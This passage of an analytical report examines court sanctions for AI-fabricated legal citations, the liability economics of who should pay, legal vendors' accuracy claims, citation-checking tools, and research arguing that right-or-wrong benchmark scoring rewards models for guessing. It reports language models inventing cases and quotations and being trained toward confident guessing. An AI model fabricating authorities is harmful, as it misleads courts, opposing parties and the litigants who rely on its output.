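The client can lose the most. Fortune (2026) describes a trust dispute in which the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal because their lawyer had cited cases that did not exist. The lawyer can now file in that court only if a second lawyer signs off. The family lost their appeal, though they might have lost it even with real citations. They could still sue the lawyer for malpractice, but they would have to pay for another case.

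Courts also spend time tracing false citations, and nobody compensates them for it. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post from the research centre Princeton CITP, points to the large amount of work this takes. Judges set Rule 11 fines to deter lawyers, not to match those hours. A sanction also can't shift any of the burden to the lawyer if nobody notices the false citation. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* notes that some filings with false citations must go unnoticed and so appear on no list.

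### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The best-known economic test for deciding who should bear such costs comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who helped found the economic analysis of accident law. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that efficiency favours putting the costs of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". That person has a reason to prevent an accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

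For false citations, the answer depends on the type of error. Ordinary software can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation matches the decision, and a developer that builds this check pays for it once for every user. If the check cost $4 million and people used it for 100,000 briefs (both invented numbers), it would cost $40 a brief. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour bills $40 for eight minutes of work, which might be enough time to look up one or two cases.

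The lawyer can probably catch a misstated holding more easily than the developer can. Software still misses many of these errors, and the lawyer has to read the case anyway to know whether it helps the client. Calabresi's test therefore supports the courts' approach more clearly when a filing misstates a real case than when it cites one that doesn't exist. The test supports that approach least for self-represented litigants, who may not know they need to check.

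Calabresi and Melamed also argued that if nobody knows who can prevent the harm most cheaply, the cost should go to the party who can most easily get the right person to act. A large law firm could do this by demanding a better product from its vendor. Someone with a free chatbot account has no influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI could prompt millions of users to check by showing a link or warning beside each case.

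The cost of running the legal system also matters. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* lists it as one of three kinds of cost that Calabresi wanted the law to reduce, along with the cost of accidents and their prevention and the cost of spreading risk. Sanctions keep this cost low because the lawyer is already before the judge, and the court can establish within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. A suit against a developer would require evidence about how the model works and whether a better one would have prevented the loss.

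### How a user's loss can reach the developer

A developer that never pays damages can still lose money from false citations if buyers care about them. Suppose, for illustration, that one drafting tool leads lawyers to file false citations in 2 per cent of briefs and another in 0.5 per cent, and that each such filing costs the lawyer $2,000. A lawyer who knew these figures would expect to lose $40 a brief with the first tool and $10 with the second, so would pay up to $30 more a brief for the second. A developer that could make the improvement for less than $30 a brief would profit from it.

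Daughety and Reinganum (2010) model this formally in their survey of the theory, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*. A buyer subtracts the loss she expects to bear, *u*, from what she will pay. The seller bears the production cost, *c*, and any liability, *v*. The seller's profit therefore depends on the sum *u* + *v* + *c*, whoever bears the harm at first, and the seller chooses the level of care that minimises this sum. In this idealised market, having no seller liability is best, because lawsuits cost money and the price already gives sellers a reason to take care.

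That conclusion holds only if buyers can see how much care the seller has taken and know as much about the risk as the seller does. It also leaves out harm to anyone else, and much of the harm from false citations falls on opponents and courts.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, found that when someone using a product such as a gun or lawnmower harms another person, making only the user pay is best if the user can cover all the harm. The user then takes proper care and will pay extra for a safer product, so competing manufacturers supply one. This is the strongest economic argument for sanctioning lawyers, since a lawyer who must pay the opponent's fees has a reason to want a more truthful tool.

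The argument fails if users cannot pay, because manufacturers then design products for buyers who ignore part of the harm. Hay and Spier note that the result is similar if users have money but courts rarely hold them responsible. Both problems arise with false citations. Most of the American decisions concern self-represented litigants, many of whom could not pay a large award. A judge can partly make up for a low chance of detection with a larger penalty, but only if the person who filed the citation can pay it. If a court catches one false filing in ten, a $20,000 penalty costs careless lawyers an average of $2,000 per false filing.

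Buyers may also misjudge the risk. According to Daughety and Reinganum, the economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that a competitive market without liability will not produce the right level of safety if buyers misjudge how safe a product is. Making the seller pay for the harm, even if it took care, corrects this because the seller's choice of safety no longer depends on what buyers believe. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, added that this rule can lead a seller with market power to supply too little of the product. If the seller has enough market power, holding it liable only for carelessness may be better.

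Schwartz misjudged the risk because he thought ChatGPT was a search engine. Most lawyers now know that AI invents cases, but to choose between two products they need to know how often each one does it. Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* gives buyers accuracy figures of 95 per cent for professional legal tools and 60 to 70 per cent for consumer tools. One of the company's own products had scored far lower on Stanford's hard questions, and a law firm cannot tell from any overall accuracy figure how many of its briefs would contain a false quotation.

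Sellers may have little reason to clear this up. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extended Spence's model to sellers who can influence what buyers believe. In their model of a competitive market, misleading advertising could be profitable, but advertising that corrected buyers' mistakes never was. A seller whose customers overrate its product would pay to inform them and then have to lower the price or offer a better warranty. The model leaves out reputation and legal penalties for deception, which give real vendors some reason to be honest.

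### A $4 million fix

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could prevent 5,000 false filings by adding a citation check, and that each would have cost the people involved $2,000. The check saves them $10 million. If it costs $4 million to build and run, it is worth having, but the developer profits only if it receives more than 40 per cent of the saving, or $800 for each false filing prevented.

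Suppose that, without a fee award, the lawyer who files the brief bears $600 of the $2,000 loss, the client $400, the opponent $700 and the court $300. For the table, suppose also that the developer can charge lawyers the full amount they would pay to avoid their own losses.

| (All numbers invented) | Developer gains per false filing prevented | Total gain | Does the fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
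| Lawyers know the risk and bear only their own loss | $600 | $3 million | No |
| Judges also make them repay one opponent in five | $740 | $3.7 million | No |
| Judges make them repay every opponent | $1,300 | $6.5 million | Yes |
| The same, but lawyers think the risk is half what it is | $650 | $3.25 million | No |
| Lawyers ignore the risk, but the developer must pay half of every loss | $1,000 | $5 million | Yes |

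Sanctions on lawyers can therefore be enough to make the fix profitable, but only if judges award fees regularly and lawyers know the risk. Developer liability can work even when lawyers don't know the risk, but it depends on people suing, and suing a large company over $2,000 is rarely worthwhile. If only one in ten people who lost that much recovered the full amount, liability would give the developer just $1 million of the saving. Liability can also add to what informed lawyers would pay. If lawyers would pay $3 million for their own protection and the developer expected to pay opponents $300 per false filing, the fix would be worth $4.5 million to the developer.

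A developer usually cannot charge for the whole benefit of making its model safer either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay for accidents. They will pay the developer more for access to a safer model, but the developer has to bargain over the price and receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry.

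Tsoy also considered fines on the firms, the nearest equivalent in the model to sanctions on lawyers. Higher fines increase overall safety, but once the firms are doing safety work of their own, a higher fine makes them do more of it and doesn't change the developer's spending. At that point, the firms value the developer's work mainly because it reduces the work they have to do themselves.

The comparison with lawyers is loose, because the firms in the model improve safety by training the AI further, not by checking its answers. If lawyers respond similarly, however, heavier sanctions would lead to more checking but not more truthful AI. The duty in *Park* to read every cited case could strengthen this effect, although a better tool would still save lawyers from replacing false citations and from the consequences of missing one.

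### When failures count against users

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that if several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that spares one of them gives that party less reason to invest in prevention. It observes that the person who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the part that caused the error is not.

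Blaming the user might also affect which models succeed. Court orders always identify who filed the brief, but most do not name the AI tool. A lawyer who removes five invented cases from a draft before filing has nothing to report to the court, and colleagues see a good brief that took half the usual time. Careful checking protects the court but hides the model's mistakes from people deciding whether to use it.

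This could favour a less truthful model. Suppose one program always supplies cases at a lawyer's request, while another sometimes reports that it found none. The first may seem more helpful, especially if other people remove its fabricated cases before the work is finished. It could then keep its customers, and its developer would have little commercial reason to make it report when it finds nothing.

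None of the economic works discussed here deals with court filings, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is about AI systems in general. The claim that sanctions weaken selection for truthful models is therefore inferred from theory, not measured.

The effect probably isn't large everywhere. Lawyers who remove invented cases know which program wrote them, and a firm that drafts hundreds of briefs can compare products from its own experience. The publicity around *Mata* also closely associated ChatGPT with fake cases. The inference is more plausible for people who use a free chatbot for a single lawsuit, because they may learn of its faults only when a judge does, and are unlikely to need it for another case. The recent rise in invented cases that Liu and colleagues found in ChatGPT's free models fits this pattern. But developers might also accept more errors in free models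 because better ones cost more to run.

### What developer liability could cost

Making developers pay could lead lawyers to check citations less. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent, including accidents with dangerous products. If neither party knows which one a court will later decide could have prevented the accident at lower cost, each is tempted to leave prevention to the other, because one party's care reduces the chance that either will have to pay. Lawyers now face little such uncertainty because judges have made clear that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it. A rule that divided the loss between lawyers and developers case by case could create that uncertainty.

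Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. The duty to read cited cases looks like such a rule, but courts normally enforce it only after someone has found a false citation. A rule requiring the software to check citations would be closer to what Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer, because a regulator could test for the check before anyone filed a brief.

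Hay and Spier suggest another way to keep users careful: make the user pay first and have the manufacturer cover only what the user cannot. A lawyer who could pay would then have the same reason to check citations as now. The developer would pay mostly for harm caused by people without money, who have less to lose from a fine anyway.

But making developers pay for the harm could raise prices for everyone, and Hay and Spier show that careful users may be the first to leave. Suppose 90 careful people each cause $10 of harm a year with a chatbot and ten careless people each cause $910. The average is $100, so a developer that had to pay for the harm and could not tell the two groups apart would need to charge everyone $100. If the chatbot is worth only $60 a year to the careful users, they would all stop using it. The price would then have to rise to $910, which the careless users would still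 pay if they valued the chatbot at $1,000. Liability would prevent only $900 of the $10,000 in harm, and 90 people would lose a tool worth more to them than the harm they caused.

These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the possibility that the developer could make the chatbot safer. A developer that can cheaply block invented cases might do that instead of raising the price. Errors of interpretation would be harder to eliminate, so a developer liable for those might refuse to answer legal questions. A tenant who only wants to understand a court letter would then lose help, though a determined litigant might find another program.

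Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made a more general case for caution, asking whether product liability is worth its costs for widely sold products. As Daughety and Reinganum summarise their argument, sellers should pay only for harm to third parties, because buyers already account for their own expected losses in the price they will pay. By that reasoning, a lawyer sanctioned for false citations has only a weak claim against the developer, as a buyer. If a litigant who used false citations cannot pay, the opponent is a third party and has a much stronger claim. Nippon is in roughly that opponent's position in its suit against OpenAI, although false citations are only a small part of its complaint.

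## Did developers and legal buyers move towards more truthful systems?

Lawyers who can be sanctioned for false citations have a reason to pay for software that avoids them. Companies that sell legal research tools saw this early and have advertised accuracy since 2023. The developers of general models such as GPT and Claude have also worked to reduce hallucination, but lawyers are only some of their customers, so that work is harder to connect to the sanctions.

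### From "hallucination-free" to "greater accuracy"

In October 2023, four months after Judge Castel's order in *Mata*, LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, promising "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in a headline. That promise covered only the links, so it was compatible with the company's more modest claim, further down, that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content".

Serena Wellen, who manages products at LexisNexis, repeated the claim in a 2024 article but told users to check any citation without a link. Magesh and colleagues quoted the article in June 2024, so LexisNexis may have narrowed its promise before their results came out, unless it edited the article later.

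Wellen's article for British readers, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, leaves out the phrase "hallucination-free". The American article promises that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", while the undated British one promises that "all results have linked legal citations". Readers of the British version can expect to look up the source, but have no assurance about what they will find.

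By May 2025 the product's slogan had changed to "reduces hallucinations", but the claim about its citations had changed less. *No Surprises* (Wellen, 2025) still described them as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources", and added that the software flags any citation it can't link. A year later, LexisNexis (2026) announced an expanded version of the product, advertising "greater accuracy, consistency, confidence and control" and listing verification tools among the requirements of legal work.

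LexisNexis did not explain these changes. The Stanford results are one possible reason. Another is that vague claims are harder for customers to enforce as warranties.

The marketing claims for CoCounsel became less absolute. In 2023 Casetext, which Thomson Reuters was buying, advertised that CoCounsel would either answer from reliable sources or not "answer at all", according to Magesh and colleagues. In late 2025 or later, Thomson Reuters claimed that CoCounsel Legal was more than 95 per cent accurate, but cited no test.

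### How retrieval works, and how it goes wrong

Both companies based their claims on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model works from documents that a search has found. The search usually converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can find passages that make a similar point in different words. Magesh and colleagues compare the model's task to an open-book exam. When asked for the date of an obscure case, the model can copy the year from the record instead of guessing a likely one.

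In her British article, Wellen lists five checks that Lexis+ AI makes for every question:

- It searches by words and by meaning.
- It favours recent material.
- It ranks results using Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that shows how later courts have treated a decision.
- It moves important cases and courts up the list.
- It confirms that the cases it cites are real.

Four of these checks help choose documents, and the fifth catches invented cases. As she describes them, none compares what the answer says about a case with what the court held.

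The search can also choose the wrong case. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictitious judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, probably because of the name. In law, a passage can closely match the question and still be useless because it comes from another state or a higher court has since rejected it. Lexis+ AI also applied *Casey*'s "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

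A model that retrieves the right case can still describe it incorrectly. The researchers point out that a model may have seen far more text in training about a general rule than about an exception to it. It may then state the general rule even though the retrieved document contains the exception. Legal answers also often combine several decisions, and the model can misstate how they fit together even if it quotes each one accurately.

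### Sanctions as advertising

Vendors have used the court cases to sell these products. In *No Surprises*, Wellen quoted Judge Wilner's alarm at the nonexistent decisions cited in *Lacey*, asked whether lawyers could trust their legal AI, and said they could trust her own company's. She blamed "AI tools" in general, but two of the three tools in *Lacey* were Thomson Reuters products made for lawyers. The record does not establish which tool, if any, caused the errors.

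Thomson Reuters presented several sanctions cases as examples of "consumer AI malpractice" and offered CoCounsel as the alternative. *Mata* fits that description because Schwartz used ChatGPT. Another example doesn't, because the lawyer, who worked at the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, used what Thomson Reuters itself calls "an internal AI program". The court fined him $3,000 in February 2025 and removed him from the case. In *Farris*, as Berman noted, the tool was CoCounsel.

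The Stanford test gives the contrast with consumer chatbots some basis, but the sanctions cases don't, because they reveal no error rates.

Thomson Reuters can sell AI tools to judges for checking briefs, as well as to lawyers for drafting them. It used *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025 in which the briefs contained much inaccurate legal authority, to recommend CoCounsel to courts. On its page for judges, it warns about filings drafted with "unreliable consumer AI tools" and offers software that finds citation problems in briefs.

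These advertisements are good evidence that sanctions affected how vendors sold their software. They are much weaker evidence that the software became more accurate.

### What citation checkers catch

Simple, inexpensive technology for catching most invented cases has existed for years. In April 2024 the Free Law Project (2024), the non-profit organisation behind CourtListener, announced a service that lets other programs look up citations automatically and returns either the matching decision or a "not found" code. The organisation had already hosted an unofficial version "for many years", which a person could use to look up one citation at a time.

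Commercial products followed as sanctions increased. LawDroid, a legal software company, launched CiteCheck AI in June 2025, when Charlotin's list had about 160 cases. LawSites (2025), a legal technology blog, presented it as a way for lawyers to protect themselves after *Mata* and later cases.

BriefCatch, which sells writing software to lawyers, launched RealityCheck in March 2026. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026), the program first compares case names, courts and volume numbers with legal databases, without using AI. An AI system then checks whether each quotation appears in the decision and whether the decision supports the point it is cited for. The program marks each citation green, yellow or red and gives the reason.

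LexisNexis added a feature called Shepard's Verify in May 2026. The company described it as confirming that a "cited authority exists and is retrievable". LawSites (2026) inferred from this description that the feature does not check whether the authority supports the point.

In September 2026, Filevine, another legal software company, showed a checker that goes further: it can label a citation "mischaracterized" or "wrong case name" as well as verified or unverified. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) describes a brief that cited an appeals court as holding that "100% healed" policies, which require employees to recover fully before returning to work, violate disability law. The checker reported that the phrase appeared in the opinion only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty. Another brief relied on *Knight v. Baptist Hospital of Miami* for the principle that punishing similar employees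 differently is evidence that the employer's excuse is false. The sentence it quoted was not in the opinion, and the court had found that the employees were not similar.

| Checker | Does the case exist? | Is the quotation in it? | Does it support the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Law Project's lookup | Yes | No | No |
| Shepard's Verify | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| RealityCheck | Yes | Yes, using AI | Yes, using AI |
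| Filevine's checker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Charlotin used his collection of cases to build PelAIkan, which he describes as an automated reference checker that also detects hallucinations. Some entries in the collection link to PelAIkan's reports, and readers can ask him for a demonstration. His description gives no error rate. The reports show what the program found in particular filings, but a buyer would also need to know what it missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

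The demonstrations of the commercial products have the same limitation. Filevine used briefs in which courts had already found problems. Above the Law ran RealityCheck on a brief that the law firm Gordon Rees had already admitted contained hallucinations. A checker that flagged every citation would pass both tests. A fair test would include briefs with no errors and briefs whose errors the company did not know about in advance.

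False alarms matter more as the drafting software improves. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false citations and wrongly flags 3 per cent of genuine ones (all numbers here are invented). If 50 of every 1,000 citations are false, it raises 45 correct alarms and about 29 false ones, so most alarms are correct. If a better model reduces the false citations to ten, the same checker raises nine correct alarms and about 30 false ones. A lawyer who finds that about three in four alarms are false may start to ignore them.

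A checker that examines only the citations in a brief also can't detect an important case that the brief leaves out. Schwartz asked ChatGPT only for decisions in his favour. If it had given him real ones and omitted stronger precedents on the other side, a citation checker would have flagged nothing.

### What lawyers were buying

Product launches show what companies expect to sell, which is only indirect evidence of what law firms want. Magesh and colleagues reported that at least 41 of the 100 largest American firms had begun to use some form of AI by January 2024, and that 35 per cent of a wider group of 384 firms were working with at least one generative AI provider. These figures show that *Mata* did not keep large firms from using AI, but they don't show whether accuracy decided which products the firms chose.

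Speed and cost probably mattered a great deal. On its current sales page for *Lexis+ with Protégé*, LexisNexis advertises a 344 per cent return on investment over three years for large law firms, based on a study it commissioned. Some of that return could come from avoiding errors, but a buyer who wants to save hours has a different priority from one who mainly fears a sanction.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers value the checks. LexisNexis tried its automated workflows on its own legal team, and its general counsel, Alex Smyth, praised the ability to check every citation. In Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis launches Protégé AI Workflows for Legal Professionals*, she called citations "a big spot where lawyers generally have been burned by AI". She works for the seller, so her remark is weak evidence about other buyers.

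Courts and regulators may increase the demand for checking, regardless of what lawyers prefer. The California State Bar has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify every AI output. If such rules spread, tools like Shepard's Verify are likely to become "essential compliance infrastructure", according to LawSites. BriefCatch offers RealityCheck to the federal and state courts that already use its software. Its founder, Ross Guberman, told Above the Law that lawyers would then have to decide "whether you want the court to find the errors before you do".

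BriefCatch also tells customers that the problem is tools that are "structurally prone to fabrication", not careless lawyers. That is close to the argument that developers should make better models, but the company's solution is another product for the lawyer to buy. It also used the sanctions to market RealityCheck, pointing at launch to the more than 1,000 decisions in Charlotin's list, according to the technology news site IT Brief Australia.

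A drafting program that looks up every citation and removes the false ones before showing the text is a more truthful system, even though the language model inside it still invents cases. The difference between catching errors and preventing them matters when the check is a separate product, because a law firm can buy it, but someone who asks a free chatbot for help with an eviction will probably never hear of it.

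### Why a model learns to guess

Legal vendors usually build on existing language models. Lexis+ AI used Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 when it launched, so LexisNexis had a way to tell developers what lawyers needed. In the launch announcement, LexisNexis quoted an Anthropic manager who said the two companies had built a custom model for legal work. He mentioned safety and better performance at writing memos, finding relevant cases and summarising documents, but not invented citations.

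The most detailed explanation of hallucination from a developer came in September 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training produces some false statements and that the usual tests then reward models for continuing to make them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

A model starts by learning to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so if the text mentions a stranger's birthday only once, the model has little evidence to learn it from. Kalai and Vempala had shown earlier that the share of facts appearing exactly once sets a rough minimum for errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The theory assumes that the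 text contains no errors, so real models may do worse.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on that task, minus correction terms that are often small. A model that cannot distinguish real citations from plausible false ones should therefore be expected to write false ones.

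Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and measure the results with standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine of them marked answers simply as right or wrong. The other test gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

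They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, *t*. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 per cent sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. At exactly 75 per cent the two choices are equal. (The paper gives the penalty for this level as two, which must be a slip, because a penalty of two corresponds to a confidence level of two-thirds.)

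The same formula can express what a false citation costs a lawyer. If a genuine case saves $50 of research and a false one costs $450 on average, counting the chance of a sanction, the false citation costs nine times what the genuine one saves. The lawyer should then want the program to offer a case only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that the case is genuine. A larger fine would raise the confidence level the lawyer should want, but it would not change the model's behaviour unless the developer used a similar penalty in training or testing. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the user and the task, and preferred to state a confidence level in each question.

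Retrieval does not remove the problem, because a model that searches and finds nothing convincing still scores better on most tests by guessing. The researchers also don't expect special hallucination tests to be enough while the main tests reward guessing. They quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

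Kalai and colleagues' argument is simplest when a question has one short answer. A brief contains many citations, and a model can avoid a doubtful one by choosing a better-known case, making the point without citing authority, or warning the reader. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that longer texts need to be judged by degrees of error. To apply their rule to legal drafting, someone would have to decide how to score a brief that has nine sound citations and one false one.

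### Do newer models admit uncertainty?

OpenAI's article about the paper, which Judge Elrod cited in *Fletcher*, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose to be hard for models. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the last applies the three-point penalty to them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions with the penalty |
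|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |

Under ordinary marking, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, it scores far lower. The newer model is better for anyone who would rather have no answer than a false one. But more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, and a model that declined every question would have scored higher than both with the penalty. The instructions given to the models didn't mention the penalty, so these scores don't show how the models would behave if they did.

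OpenAI chose this comparison to illustrate its argument, and the questions had nothing to do with drafting a brief. Liu and colleagues' independent test was much closer to what litigants ask for, and there GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o model. A model can decline trivia questions more often and still invent a citation when a user asks for a finished legal document. Chen's test also suggests this, since nearly all the models usually gave wrong answers on recall tasks instead of declining.

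### Did court cases influence the developers?

One research paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), does give the sanctions as a reason for its work. Its introduction mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000, the penalty in *Mata*, for submitting invented cases "that they believed were correct". This leaves out Judge Castel's finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. Kalai did this work at Microsoft Research and later moved to OpenAI, where he led the 2025 paper.

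This shows that news of the sanction reached a researcher who later studied hallucination for a leading developer, but not that the sanction caused the research. Kalai and Vempala also mention danger to patients, wide media coverage and a presidential order on AI. The main examples in the 2025 paper are birthdays and the title of Kalai's dissertation, and its references include no court case.

Some of the technical work predates the sanctions, so they can't explain it. Kalai and colleagues cite retrieval research from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legal vendors adopted retrieval after *Mata*, but others had already developed the method for general questions.

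From 29 October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to give legal advice, although some lawyers had expected it to stop, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability for the output.

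Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) quotes several lawyers who also thought OpenAI was trying to move responsibility to users. One of them, Brenda Leong, said the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. OpenAI did not answer a question about its intentions. Its published reason was that it wanted one set of policies for all its products.

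The rule probably did not originate with the sanctions. According to its changelog, OpenAI issued more specific guidance on high-risk industries on 15 February 2023, two weeks before Mata's lawyers filed their brief. Its March 2023 policies already restricted tailored legal advice. Companies that help people with legal documents also had other reasons to use such wording. LegalZoom, which has spent more than a decade fighting claims that it practises law without a licence, tells customers in the first line of its terms that it is not a law firm.

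OpenAI changed the rule again in October 2026, with effect from 20 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. The rule no longer includes the words "legal or medical". It covers a company that offers people a legal chatbot, but it seems not to cover a person who asks ChatGPT about their own lawsuit.

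The new policies also extend a rule on automation. The 2025 version prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in law and other sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 version also covers "actions", including "submissions", so an AI agent that filed a brief without anyone reading it would probably break the rule. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* describes this as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses and does not mention court sanctions. The change came while *Nippon* was pending, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. Like the judges' orders, the rule requires a person to review the work and sets no standard for the accuracy of the text.

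### Less demand, or demand for something else?

Legal vendors have competed on accuracy throughout, and they have used the sanctions to do so. They should have had less reason to compete on it if blaming lawyers had reduced the demand for truthful software. That theory is more plausible for general chatbots, whose developers can point to warnings and usage policies when a user relies on a false answer. The GPT-5.1 result fits the theory but has other possible explanations.

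There is stronger evidence that sanctions increased the demand for checking. Vendors cite the court cases in their advertising, and the new checkers target the errors that judges have punished. Tsoy's model would also predict this if it applied to lawyers. It is less certain that checking replaced prevention. When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in 2023, the product already combined retrieval with a citation check, and users could verify their own citations with it. A firm can buy both a better research tool and a checker, and some of the money spent on checkers might otherwise not have been spent.

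Sanctions probably made little difference to the general models. Wrong answers are a problem in medicine, programming and ordinary search, so developers would have had reasons to reduce them even if no lawyer had ever cited *Varghese*. The publicity may have added to those reasons, as Kalai and Vempala's introduction suggests. Nothing in their work or in OpenAI's policies indicates that anyone did less to reduce wrong answers because a court punished the lawyer rather than the company.

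Checking tools have least helped people without lawyers, who account for most of the American decisions. Legal vendors sell mainly to law firms, companies and courts. A judge with a good checker will find more of a self-represented litigant's false citations, while the litigant still depends on whatever checking a free chatbot does before it answers.
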